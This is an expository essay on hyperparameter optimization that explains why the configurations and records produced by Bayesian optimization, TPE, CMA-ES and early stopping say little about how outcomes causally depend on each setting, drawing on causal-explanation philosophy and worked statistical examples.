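# Why configurations found by automated optimization say little about how outcomes depend on each choice

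## The difference between finding a good configuration and knowing what it depends on

Training a machine-learning model adjusts its parameters, often billions of them, until the model fits its data. Before training starts, somebody has to make a much smaller number of choices, such as how large a step the training procedure takes at each update, how many layers the model has, and whether to include an optional component. Practitioners call these choices hyperparameters. A plainer word is *setting*, which covers any adjustable choice in a system's design or training.

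People often still choose settings by hand, but programs now choose many of them by trying many combinations and returning the best they find. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's success depended critically on settings that another program had tuned.

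An automated search can succeed in finding a configuration that works while revealing almost nothing about how the result depends on each setting. People need that information when they must approve, modify or repair a system they did not design. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which users of automated tools asked for interpretability. In one of these studies, users preferred manual development for high-stakes projects because the automated tools lacked it.

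### A small language model with six settings

In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained a 33-million-parameter version of the Llama language model 1,024 times on web text, varying six settings between runs. These were the learning rate, which is the size of the update step; β1 and β2, which control how much weight past updates carry in the update rule, Adam; the number of warmup steps, over which the learning rate climbs to its full value; weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero; and dropout, the fraction of the network switched off at random during training.

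A *configuration* assigns a value to each of the six settings. A *trial* is the evaluation of one configuration, here by one training run. The *objective* is the measured outcome that the search is meant to improve. Here it is cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The *search record* lists every configuration tried and its result, here in a table with 1,024 rows and seven columns. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) call this kind of table the archive in *Hyperparameter Optimization*.

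Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_6)$ be a configuration and $f(x)$ its objective. Two runs with the same configuration but different random seeds end with different losses, so Lourie and colleagues define the objective as an average, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]$, and treat a single trial as a draw $Y = f(x) + \text{noise}$. They measured the noise for an image classifier by retraining each of eight configurations 128 times. Except among the worst configurations, the standard deviation of the error rate was about 0.12 percentage points. The difference between two single trials then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, so a much smaller gap between two trials is weak evidence that the difference in their settings affected the error.

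Nobody has a usable formula for $f$, so the way to learn its value at $x$ is to run the trial. Tuning aims to return a single configuration, either an $x^*$ that minimizes $f$ or, more often, as Franceschi and colleagues concede, a "reasonably good" one found as quickly as possible.

*Counterfactual dependence* is a different quantity: how the outcome would differ if somebody changed a setting and held the rest as specified, $f(x') - f(x)$. A minimum does not supply these differences. Take two made-up objectives with two settings each:

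$$f_A(x) = 3 + (x_1 - 1)^2$$

$$f_B(x) = 3 + (x_1 - 1)^2 + 50\,(x_2 - 2)^2$$

A search that returns the configuration (1, 2) with a loss of 3 has solved both problems. The second setting has no effect on the loss under $f_A$, but under $f_B$, moving it by 0.2 raises the loss from 3 to 5.

Real objectives can look much like this close to their best point. Lourie and colleagues found that over a wide region, which took in 44% of the language model's trials, the surface is roughly quadratic:

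$$f(x) \approx f(x^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - x^*)^{\top} H (x - x^*)$$

Here $H$ is a symmetric table of curvatures. With six settings it has 21 distinct entries, which determine how much any small change would worsen the result. The winning row gives an estimate of $x^*$ and $f(x^*)$, but not of any of these entries. Some directions may be entirely flat, so the winning row can give a very precise value for a setting that makes no difference. The paper has a method for estimating how many directions matter, but it requires the spread of scores over many trials and doesn't identify which settings are involved.

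### What it takes to know why

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation fits this distinction closely. Woodward (1997) argued that an explanation places an outcome among alternative possibilities and shows what determines which one occurs. His 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, develops the account more fully. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the book treats the possibility of intervention and manipulation as essential to both causation and explanation.

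The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* states that a causal explanation needs a true generalization linking the outcome to its causes and a statement of the values those causes actually had. Together, these must show how the outcome would have changed if the values had been different. An *intervention* is an unconfounded manipulation of a cause that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that cause. A randomized experiment is the standard example.

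Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height equals a constant times the water it receives, plus another constant times the fertilizer, plus an unknown error. This formula explains the plant's height, even though it is far from a law of nature, provided that an extra litre of water would have made the difference it predicts. They suggest that the formula should hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. A formula that is right at scattered points but wrong between them explains nothing, however many points there are.

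Above that threshold, explanations vary in depth. A deeper explanation stays correct over a wider range of interventions, or includes variables that a shallower one left in the background. Someone who knows only that the plant would not have reached this height without this much water can answer just one question. For Hitchcock and Woodward, covering more systems does not make an explanation deeper. In tuning, a configuration that does well on twenty datasets is a useful default, but its success on the other nineteen adds nothing to our knowledge of how the loss on the first depends on the learning rate.

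The plant example also shows why interventions need to be defined carefully. The same total amount of water will not produce the same height if it is all given on the last day of the season, so "total water" is too coarse a variable. Similarly, many training recipes lower the learning rate during a run to a tenth of its peak, so raising the peak also raises the final rate. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that the best peak rate is lower under this convention than under a recipe that fixes a small final rate. A curve of loss against "the learning rate" under the first recipe therefore mixes the effect of changing the peak with the effect of changing the final rate.

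Philosophers who hold that explanations describe mechanisms require more than Woodward does. They object that a correct relation between input and output is not enough, since a clinical trial can establish that a drug works without showing how. That is a fair objection to many effect curves in machine learning, but a winning configuration by itself fails even Woodward's weaker test.

### Local, contrastive and global questions

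Questions about what would have happened otherwise come in three kinds, and they need different trials.

A *local* question concerns the effect of a small change to the winning configuration, $f(x^* + \delta) - f(x^*)$, where $\delta$ alters one setting slightly. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) reports that, with the learning rate held at its best value, performance rose and then fell as the batch size (the amount of data per update) increased. The paper's explanation is that small batches make the updates noisy, while very large ones leave too few updates within a fixed compute budget. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the batch sizes ran from 256 to 1,600, a wide range for a local question. Smaller changes often have very little effect. *Predictable Scale* reports a stable plateau around the best learning rate and batch size in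 its experiments on small language models.

A *contrastive* question compares the winner $x^*$ with a particular alternative, usually the default $x^0$. Measuring the total difference, $f(x^0) - f(x^*)$, takes two trials, but dividing it among the settings takes many more. Wever and colleagues consider every configuration that takes each value from either the winner or the default, and with six settings there are 64 of these.

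There may be no fact about how credit for a result divides among the settings. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, the statistician George Box describes an experimenter who changes one factor at a time, putting a doe alone in the hutch, then a buck alone, and gets no young. Only the two together have an effect. This is an *interaction*, a case in which the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Wever and colleagues adopt, would give each rabbit half the credit. This is a reasonable enough convention, but the halves are not separate effects, because neither rabbit produces any young alone.

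The *global* question is which settings account for most of the variation in $f$ across the whole search space, and which can safely be ignored. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (2026) addresses this question, separating settings that dominate performance from those that can be held fixed. An answer has to specify a range for each setting and a distribution over configurations, because the variation in $f$ depends on both.

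The last two can have quite different answers for the same system. In a toy problem from Wever and colleagues, one setting has two possible values and another has several. Each adds one point to the score at its single best value and nothing otherwise. Compared with a default that has both settings wrong, each setting deserves one point of credit. If the second setting has ten values and configurations are drawn uniformly, the first setting contributes a variance of 0.25 and the second 0.09, so the first accounts for about 74% of the total. If the second setting has a hundred values, still with one good one, the first setting's share rises to about 96%, although the best configuration and the default are unchanged.

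All three kinds of question also require a decision about the other settings. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning neural networks, recommends retuning the learning rate for each number of hidden layers before comparing them, because the best learning rate generally changes with depth. Holding the learning rate fixed instead measures the effect of adding a layer and changing nothing else, which may well be what an engineer making a quick repair wants to know. Sometimes the other settings can't simply be carried over. Adam's β2 has no counterpart in Nesterov momentum, another update rule, and although both rules have a learning rate, its workable range typically differs between them by several orders of magnitude.

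### One row, and a thousand

The winning configuration alone supports none of these answers, because each requires a comparison and the winner is only one result. Adding the default configuration's result gives the total difference in outcome between the two, but doesn't show how much each changed setting contributed to it.

The technical report for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a language model, compares the developers' predicted best learning rate with the one implied by the published formula for another model, Laguna. At the same batch size, the figures were 0.00051 and 0.00016. Both models use the same update rule, but their learning rates follow different schedules during training. Doubling Laguna's figure to allow for this, a correction the report describes as approximate, gives 0.00032, which is still below 0.00051. The developers also found that their own result depended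 strongly on the dataset used to measure the loss and on the form of the fitted curve. Any of this might explain the remaining gap, and finding out which does would require trials that change one difference at a time, not just a comparison of optima from two different systems.

The full search record is more useful, but not equally so for every question. Most optimizers move towards promising regions, and *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) shows that this leaves other regions thinly explored and their effects poorly estimated. The record therefore has the most data for local questions, which concern small changes to the winner. Even there, small effects are hard to measure because the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so halving a change quarters its effect on the loss while the noise stays the same.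 Contrastive questions, which ask why the winner beats the default, need runs that mix settings from the two, and these will mostly be missing unless the search happened to try them. Global questions, which concern effects across the whole search space, depend heavily on the thinly explored regions.

The 1,024 runs of the small language model came from random search, which ignores earlier results, so they cover the space of configurations far more evenly than a search guided by those results would. But random search redraws every setting for each run, so two runs that differ in learning rate will almost always differ in the other continuous settings too. To isolate the effect of one setting, an analyst has to fit a statistical model to the runs and compare its predictions.

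In one respect any such record is much better than the data from which people usually try to infer causes. Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, warned that a regression on "happenstance data" may predict well and still be totally misleading about causation. Suppose that a furnace operator raises the temperature whenever the ore is poor. The log will show high temperatures alongside bad metal, and a reader who knows nothing of the ore will blame the heat. A tuning program sets the learning rate itself, and its reason for choosing a value has no other route to the loss. Each trial is a real intervention in Woodward's sense, and its result is a fair draw from the outcomes possible at that configuration. (Picking out the lowest loss afterwards does favour lucky seeds.)

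The way an optimizer chooses its trials can make it hard to tell which settings matter. If the good early runs happened to combine a high learning rate with a long warmup, the program may keep using the two together, and the results will hardly separate their effects. Google's guide warns against adopting changes that were present in good runs "merely through historical accident". A run with the high learning rate and a short warmup would show whether the long warmup mattered, but a program that chooses trials only to lower the loss may never try it.

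## Where automated search spends its trials

Unlike random search, most methods use earlier results to choose what to try next, and they repeatedly try configurations close to the best ones found so far. How strongly they favour these configurations depends on the method and its settings.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization suits objectives that are slow or expensive to measure. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, puts the typical limits at a few hundred evaluations and about 20 settings. The search opens with some trials spread over the whole space, often at random. These are the only trials whose location owes nothing to earlier results. After that the program repeats a cycle:

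1. It fits a *surrogate model* to the search record. This is a statistical model that predicts the objective for untried configurations.
2. It scores candidate configurations with a rule called the *acquisition function*.
3. It runs the trial with the best score.
4. It adds the result to the record and refits the surrogate.

*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that the most common surrogate is a Gaussian process. For any configuration $x$, it gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The prediction combines a prior guess with the measured results, usually giving more weight to nearby ones. Without measurement noise, $\sigma(x)$ is zero at configurations the program has tried and grows with distance from them.

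Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, give formulas for two popular acquisition functions. Take the objective to be a loss, so that lower is better, and let $f_{\text{best}}$ be the lowest loss so far. *Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a trial at $x$ would beat that loss, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

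$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \sigma(x)\,\big[\gamma(x)\,\Phi(\gamma(x)) + \phi(\gamma(x))\big], \qquad \gamma(x) = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The program runs the candidate with the highest value. The *lower confidence bound* is simpler:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(x) = \mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

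The program runs the candidate with the lowest value. The exploration weight $\kappa$ sets how much uncertainty counts in a candidate's favour.

To see how these rules work, suppose the best loss so far is 3.00 and the program is choosing among three candidates. A is close to the current best, B is in a less explored area, and C is in an equally unexplored area where the surrogate predicts bad results.

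| Candidate | Prediction | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | LCB, κ = 1 | LCB, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.98 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| B | 3.10 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| C | 3.50 | 0.10 | 0.000000005 | 3.40 | 3.30 |

Expected improvement is highest at A, where it is about four million times its value at C. The lower confidence bound with $\kappa = 1$ also selects A, but any $\kappa$ above 1.5 selects B, so a larger exploration weight spreads the trials more widely. No value of $\kappa$ ranks C above B, because the two are equally uncertain and B has the better prediction. C is tried only after other trials have reduced the uncertainty elsewhere.

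A trial at C may be as useful as one at B for learning how the loss depends on the settings, since the surrogate's predictions are equally uncertain at both. Neither formula includes this benefit. Exploration in this sense means trying settings that might still turn out to be good.

Snoek and colleagues describe the lower confidence bound as a way to minimize *regret* over the course of a search. Regret here is the shortfall from the best possible objective, summed over all trials. Every trial at a poor configuration therefore adds to regret, even one that shows exactly where a high learning rate starts to do damage. They also propose a version of expected improvement that favours trials likely to finish quickly. This makes sense for anyone paying for computing time, but it can leave large, slow models with few trials.

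### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a popular variant of Bayesian optimization, models which settings go with good losses instead of predicting the loss from the settings. As Watanabe (2023) explains in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, the program runs some random trials, splits the record into a better group and a worse group, and estimates how densely each group occupies each part of the search space. It then draws candidates from the density of the better group, $l(x)$, and runs the one with the highest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the density of the worse group. Most candidates are therefore near configurations that have already done well. Watanabe calls the method exploitative and "inclined to search locally".

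The size of the better group controls how locally the method searches. One standard rule takes the best 15% of trials, a figure Franceschi and colleagues also use as an example. Another takes a fraction $0.25/\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ trials. After 100 trials, the first rule puts 15 in the better group and the second only three. The smaller group makes the search broader. The density $l(x)$ includes a broad component that covers the whole range, and with equal weights this component counts as one extra member of the group. It makes up a quarter of the density when the group has three members and a sixteenth when it has 15. A small group also produces a narrow peak, which a few bad results nearby are enough to cancel.

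Concentrating trials heavily can slow even the search itself. On a standard test function, Watanabe found that the 15% rule needed about 500 evaluations to reach the best region, while the more scattered search needed about 100.

The recorded trials are skewed in their results as well as their locations. A footnote in *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum* (2020) describes the observed points as "heavily biased towards low values due to the optimization process", where low values are good. TPE accounts for this by moving its threshold as the results improve.

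### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods measure every configuration in a population, keep the best (selection) and make new ones by randomly altering the survivors (mutation). Unless the mutations are large, each new configuration is a near copy of one that did well.

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, CMA-ES, replaces copying with a cloud of probability that moves and changes shape. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes the draw of $\lambda$ new configurations in each generation as

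$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

The mean $m$ is the centre of the cloud, the step size $\sigma$ is its overall width, and the covariance matrix $C$ gives its shape, including any tilt that makes two settings rise and fall together. After measuring the new configurations, the program moves $m$ to a weighted average of the best ones, with larger weights for better configurations.

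Next the program changes the shape. As *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) explains, part of the update to $C$ comes from the steps that led to the best configurations, so the cloud stretches in directions that have recently produced good results. *A parallel implementation of the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (2018) describes a separate rule for the step size. The program lengthens its steps when successive moves of the centre point the same way and shortens them when the moves tend to cancel out.

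The cloud can therefore grow on a long slope, but it contracts around a minimum. Suppose the search tunes one setting, the population is large, and its centre is already at the bottom of a symmetric bowl. The better half of the population is then the half nearest the centre, and its standard deviation is about 38% of the whole population's. CMA-ES contracts the cloud more gradually because it mixes such estimates with the previous covariance.

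The final shape of the cloud does carry some information about dependence. Hansen expects the best $C$ near a quadratic minimum to be proportional to the inverse of $H$, the table of curvatures introduced earlier, and cites strong empirical evidence for this but no rigorous proof. After a run that adapts well, the cloud's shape therefore shows which directions are steep and which are shallow near the winner, up to an unknown overall scale.

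It gets that picture by varying the steep directions less. In the earlier example, $f_B(x) = 3 + (x_1 - 1)^2 + 50\,(x_2 - 2)^2$, the ideal cloud is about seven times narrower along $x_2$ than along $x_1$, so the search moves the setting with the stronger effect less. At those widths, the two settings contribute equally to the variation in the recorded loss, even though the curvature along $x_2$ is 50 times that along $x_1$.

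### Runs that stop early

Many tuning programs also save computing time by abandoning weak trials before training ends. In one common scheme, successive halving, a program might train 81 configurations for one pass through the data each. It then trains the best 27 to a total of three passes, the best nine to nine passes, the best three to 27 and the best one to 81. This takes at most 405 passes, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 configurations to the end.

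The record then has 81 rows, but only one has a result from a full-length run. For 54 of the configurations, it has only the loss after one pass, which can rank configurations differently from the final loss. A long warmup keeps the learning rate low at first, so it can look bad after one pass and still be the better choice after 81. If the program drops such a configuration at the first cut, the record has no later result that would reveal the mistake.

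### The spread of trials in one benchmark

In March 2026, researchers compared nine search methods on one tuning problem and, for most of them, measured how widely the trials were spread. The problem came from autoresearch, a repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language-model agent tries to improve the training code of a small language model. The small model had about 50 million parameters, and each trial trained it for five minutes on a single GPU.

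The researchers gave most of the methods a fixed list of 14 settings to search, including the model's depth and width, the pattern of its attention layers, batch sizes, weight decay, and separate learning rates for different groups of parameters. Every method started from the same default configuration and got 24 hours of training time for each of three seeds. The objective was validation bits per byte, the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. Lower is better, and the default scored about 0.991.

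To measure spread, the researchers rescaled each setting's range to run from 0 to 1, took the standard deviation of the values tried, and averaged over the settings. Values spread uniformly over the range would give 0.289. The researchers left out the attention pattern because it is a choice from a list, which left 13 settings. They also left out runs that crashed because the model did not fit in memory.

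The table gives results for seven of the methods, from widest to narrowest. SMAC is Bayesian optimization with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, as its surrogate. LLAMBO uses a language model inside Bayesian optimization, and its results here come from the researchers' reimplementation. Centaur is the researchers' hybrid, which runs CMA-ES but lets a language model override about 30% of its proposals. The agent in the last row is a language model that reads the history of trials and names the next configuration directly.

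| Method | Mean spread per setting | Mean distance between consecutive trials | Occupied cells | Crashed runs | Best score (mean of three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.273 | 1.382 | 514 | 56% | 0.9873 |
| LLAMBO | 0.252 | 1.218 | 364 | 48% | 0.9862 |
| SMAC | 0.238 | 0.369 | 224 | 36% | 0.9778 |
| TPE | 0.196 | 0.413 | 518 | 11% | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES | 0.158 | 0.580 | about 800 | 16% | 0.9785 |
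| Centaur | 0.115 | 0.341 | 330 | 15% | 0.9763 |
| Language-model agent | 0.035 | 0.057 | 29 | 1% | 0.9904 |

TPE's 0.196 is only modestly narrower than random search's 0.273, but the difference compounds over 13 settings. If each method were represented by a 13-dimensional box with sides proportional to its average, SMAC's box would have about 17% of the volume of random search's, TPE's about 1.3%, CMA-ES's less than 0.1%, and the agent's a few trillionths.

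SMAC's successive trials were only 0.37 apart, but two of its trials picked at random were 1.19 apart on average, close to the 1.38 for random search. This is consistent with a search that explores one neighbourhood in small steps and then moves to another. An analyst who saw only the overall spread might wrongly think that SMAC had covered the space fairly evenly.

The agent had the narrowest range of trials and the worst score. It improved on the default by less than 0.001, and random search beat it comfortably. It seems to have stayed close to where it began, despite instructions to be "creative but principled". Its three seeds ended within a few ten-thousandths of one another, which a reader could easily mistake for convergence on the optimum. Centaur's trials were also tightly grouped, but it had the best score of the nine. A tight cluster of trials therefore doesn't show whether the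 search found the best region or never left its starting point.

This agent used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A version with 0.8 billion parameters behaved much the same, with a spread of 0.037. Language models don't always search so narrowly. LLAMBO used the same 27-billion-parameter model and spread its trials almost as widely as random search. The agent's poor scores also improved with a stronger model. In a follow-up from May 2026, the agent limited to the 14 settings averaged 0.9752 over five seeds with Claude Opus 4.7, level with TPE's updated 0.9755. The follow-up compared scores but not spread, so it is unclear whether the stronger agent searched more widely or just chose better places to look.

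The researchers divided each of the 13 ranges into five equal parts, which makes $5^{13}$, or about 1.2 billion, cells. Each method's trials occupied between 29 and roughly 800 of them. Even the highest count is less than a millionth of the total. One five-minute run in every cell would take a single GPU more than 11,000 years.

These counts measure the breadth of a search only roughly. CMA-ES occupied more cells than random search even though its trials lay closer together, which is possible because a tight cluster of trials that straddles cell boundaries can occupy many cells. Random search's count is also oddly low, given that it had about 750 successful runs across the three seeds and independent uniform draws would almost never share one of 1.2 billion cells.

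Random search covers the range of any single setting much better. If crashes had been spread evenly, its 750 runs would have put about 150 in each fifth of a setting's range, and about 30 in each of the 25 cells formed by any two settings. With five settings, the average falls to about one run for every four cells. Random search can therefore show broad trends and many pairwise effects, but it provides few runs for any particular combination of many settings.

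More than half of random search's runs ran out of memory, and runs with many layers or large batches are the most likely to do so. The spread figures describe only the configurations that fit in GPU memory. They also exclude the agent that could rewrite the training code, because it had no fixed list of settings along which to measure spread.

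## How concentrated trials distort estimated effects

When a search narrows in on good configurations, its record can make the most important setting look like the least important one. A made-up loss with two settings, $a$ and $b$, each running from 0 to 1, shows how this happens:

$$\text{loss} = 4(a - 0.5)^2 + (b - 0.5)^2$$

Both settings work best at 0.5, and a mistake in $a$ costs four times as much as an equal mistake in $b$.

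### Settings that the search stops varying

Suppose the trials spread a setting $u$ uniformly over an interval of width $w$ centred on 0.5. The variance of $(u - 0.5)^2$ is then

$$\frac{w^4}{80} - \left(\frac{w^2}{12}\right)^2 = \frac{w^4}{180}$$

Random search covers the whole range of both settings, so $w = 1$. The $b$ term contributes 1/180 to the variance of the loss. The $a$ term contributes 16/180, since multiplying a quantity by 4 multiplies its variance by 16. So $a$ accounts for 16/17 of the total variance, or 94%.

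Suppose an optimizer finds early on that good values of $a$ lie near 0.5. It then tries only values between 0.45 and 0.55, but still varies $b$ freely. The interval for $a$ is now a tenth as wide, so $a$'s contribution to the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and its share drops to about 0.2%. Someone reading the record of these trials would conclude that $b$ matters and $a$ doesn't, although the optimizer narrowed the range of $a$ because wrong values made the outcome so much worse.

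A window this narrow is realistic. In the autoresearch benchmark, the language-model agent's average spread per setting was 0.035, the same as for values drawn uniformly from 12% of the range. The shares change only when the search narrows one setting more than another. If the optimizer had kept both settings within the same narrow window, $a$'s share would still be 94%.

Most records also include some opening trials spread over the whole space. With 10 such trials and 90 in the narrow window, $a$'s share rises back to about 77%. Almost all of that comes from the 10 opening trials, so if an analyst discards them as a warm-up, the share falls back to 0.2%.

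Even an analyst who suspects that $a$ matters will have trouble detecting its effect inside the window. A smooth loss has zero slope at the best value of a setting when that value lies inside the setting's range. Moving $a$ from 0.5 to the edge of the window therefore raises the loss by only $4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.01$. If repeated runs of one configuration have a standard deviation of 0.02, the analyst needs 32 runs at each value for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Moving $a$ to 0 raises the loss by 1, which would be clear from a single run. Halving the distance from 0.5 multiplies the number of runs needed by 16.

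A search that gets stuck a little way from the optimum can leave a more informative record than one that reaches it. If the optimizer had settled on values of $a$ between 0.55 and 0.65, where the loss still slopes, $a$ would account for about 9% of the variance. Trials near the optimum can also be informative when a setting's best value is at the edge of its range. For example, if the loss keeps falling as a model grows until the model no longer fits in memory, the loss is still sloping at the best size, so small changes in size have measurable effects.

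### Settings that move together

A search may also vary two settings widely but always in step, like the learning rate and warmup in the earlier example. In a linear regression on two settings, a correlation of $r$ between their recorded values multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor. At $r = 0.95$ it is about 10, so 100 trials measure each separate effect about as precisely as 10 uncorrelated trials would.

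The regression can still predict well. With each setting measured in units of its own standard deviation, the estimated effect of raising both together has about half the variance it would have in uncorrelated data, but the estimated difference between the two effects has 20 times the variance. The analyst knows what happens along the path the search took, but not which setting is responsible. John Hinchen, a research specialist at the chemical company Monsanto, used computer-generated data to study the misreadings that such correlations cause. Regression on existing plant and research data had become very popular, and people already recognized correlated variables as a major pitfall.

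For example, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had an AI research agent develop a recipe with about 30 non-default choices for training a small language model. They then had the recipe condensed into ever shorter prompts, and fresh agents trained models from each. The results held up down to prompts of 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) but got sharply worse at eight. Three choices had dropped out of the prompt by then: the batch size, the relative width of some of the layers, and a normalization step in the attention layers. At least one of them probably matters, but because they disappeared together, the comparison doesn't show which.

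One extra trial can help considerably in separating the effects of two correlated settings. Suppose that both effects are linear and that someone adds one trial to the 100, with the learning rate two standard deviations above its average and the warmup two below. That trial cuts the variance of the estimated difference between the two effects by about 60%. An optimizer is unlikely to run it, however, if it predicts that the combination will do badly.

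### Records that keep only good results

Settings can also be correlated among the best configurations even when the search varied them independently. Suppose the score is $p + q$, where higher is better, and $p$ and $q$ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If we keep only the configurations that score above 1.5, which are the best eighth, $p$ and $q$ have a correlation of −0.5 among them, because a configuration with a lower $p$ needs a higher $q$ to score above 1.5. A line fitted to score against $p$ for these configurations has a slope of 0.5, although raising $p$ by one with $q$ fixed raises the score by one.

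A negative correlation among good configurations can arise with or without an interaction between the settings. If the loss were $(p + q - 1)^2$, the settings would interact, since each would have to fall as the other rose, and the good configurations would lie along a line with a negative slope. Testing configurations with both settings high would distinguish this case from the simple sum, because they perform best under the sum and among the worst under this loss.

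Companies and laboratories often store only their final settings and results. *Efficient Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Historical Examples* (2022) simulated this practice by drawing 1,000 random configurations at a time and keeping only the best of each batch. The researchers then tried to use the saved configurations to learn a function that ranks outcomes by desirability. This function was usually worse than one learned from randomly chosen examples. On one of the test problems, only two of the methods learned a ranking that correlated positively with the true one.

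### Changes made during the search

The trials in a search record are fair tests of their settings only if everything else stays the same. During long searches, people often change other things by fixing bugs, updating the data or lengthening the training runs.

Suppose weight decay has no effect, but a bug fix after trial 50 lowers every later loss by 0.03. Over the same period, the search happens to drift from weight decay values around 0.2 to values around 0.6, so the higher values appear to be 0.03 better. If the search tried both values before and after the fix, including the code version in the regression removes the false effect. If every low value came before the fix and every high value after it, the regression can't separate the two effects, because code version and weight decay are perfectly correlated ($r = 1$) and the variance inflation factor is infinite. Someone then has to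 run an old configuration on the new code to measure the effect of the fix. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, eight runs on each version would estimate the shift with a standard error of 0.01.

Stopping weak trials early causes a similar problem. Configurations that do well early are trained for longer, which is part of why their settings are associated with low final losses. An analyst therefore has to compare losses at equal training lengths.

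Slow drift is harder to handle because no single date marks the change. It also makes the errors of neighbouring trials similar, and Box warned that such errors can affect a regression "disastrously". A hundred trials whose errors fall into a few runs of high or low values contain much less information than a hundred independent trials, and the usual formulas for standard errors don't account for this.

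### Unlucky options and lucky winners

Noise does more damage when results decide what the program measures next. Imagine two configurations that each solve a task half the time. A program tries each once and gives a third trial to whichever did better, choosing the first configuration if they tie. There are four equally likely openings:

| First configuration | Second configuration | Who gets the third trial | Expected final average of the first configuration |
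|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | first | 0.25 |
| fails | succeeds | second | 0 |
| succeeds | fails | first | 0.75 |
| succeeds | succeeds | first | 0.75 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although the true success rate is 0.5. If the first configuration succeeds in its first trial, the program tries it again, which tends to bring its average back towards the true rate. If it fails and the other configuration succeeds, the program drops it and its average stays at zero. The estimate for the second configuration is biased in the same way.

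Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. For any pair of success rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the bias for the first configuration is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. They also proved that, for any number of options, averages are never too high in expectation if the program meets two conditions. Better past results must never make an option less likely to be chosen, and when the program passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. In their simulations, the bias in the best option's average soon disappeared with a method that allows for uncertainty, but not with a purely greedy one.

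Tuning programs rarely run the same configuration twice, so there is often no average for a single configuration to distort, but the estimate for a whole region can be distorted in the same way. If the first trial in a region gets an unlucky seed, the surrogate predicts poor results nearby and the program runs its next trials elsewhere, leaving that one run as the only evidence about the region.

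For the winner, the error goes the other way. The theorem concerns an option named in advance, whereas the winner is whichever option has the best score at the end, and good luck helps an option achieve that score. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, distinguish these two sources of bias, which they call sampling and choosing.

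*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the winner's inflated score its name. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, the excess is about 2.5. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the best-scoring of 100 equivalent configurations would therefore appear about 0.05 better than it is, which is five times the largest effect that $a$ can have inside its window.

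Real differences between the options reduce the excess, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their original paper gave an excess of 0.22 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes that figure to a simulation mistake and corrects it to 0.54. The excess is largest when many options have similar values, as they do when a search concentrates its trials near an optimum.

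How much this matters in practice varies a lot. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs that had results on both the validation data used to choose configurations and separate test data. At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the best validation score so far. *Overtuning* is the amount by which the current leader's test error exceeds the lowest test error of any leader so far. If the starting configuration has a test error of 0.20, a later leader reaches 0.15, and the search ends with one at 0.16, the overtuning is 0.01, or 20% of the 0.05 improvement the search could have achieved.

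About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, relative overtuning exceeded 100%, so the search finished with a configuration worse than the one it started from. These percentages exclude the many runs in which tuning hardly improved the test result. Some collections had almost no overtuning, while in two it affected more than half of the runs.

These figures come from random search and grids. In a separate comparison, Schneider and colleagues found that two Bayesian optimizers had slightly higher odds of overtuning than random search, but the overtuning was about a quarter smaller when it occurred. One of the two also found configurations with significantly better test results, so concentrating trials doesn't necessarily make the final choice worse.

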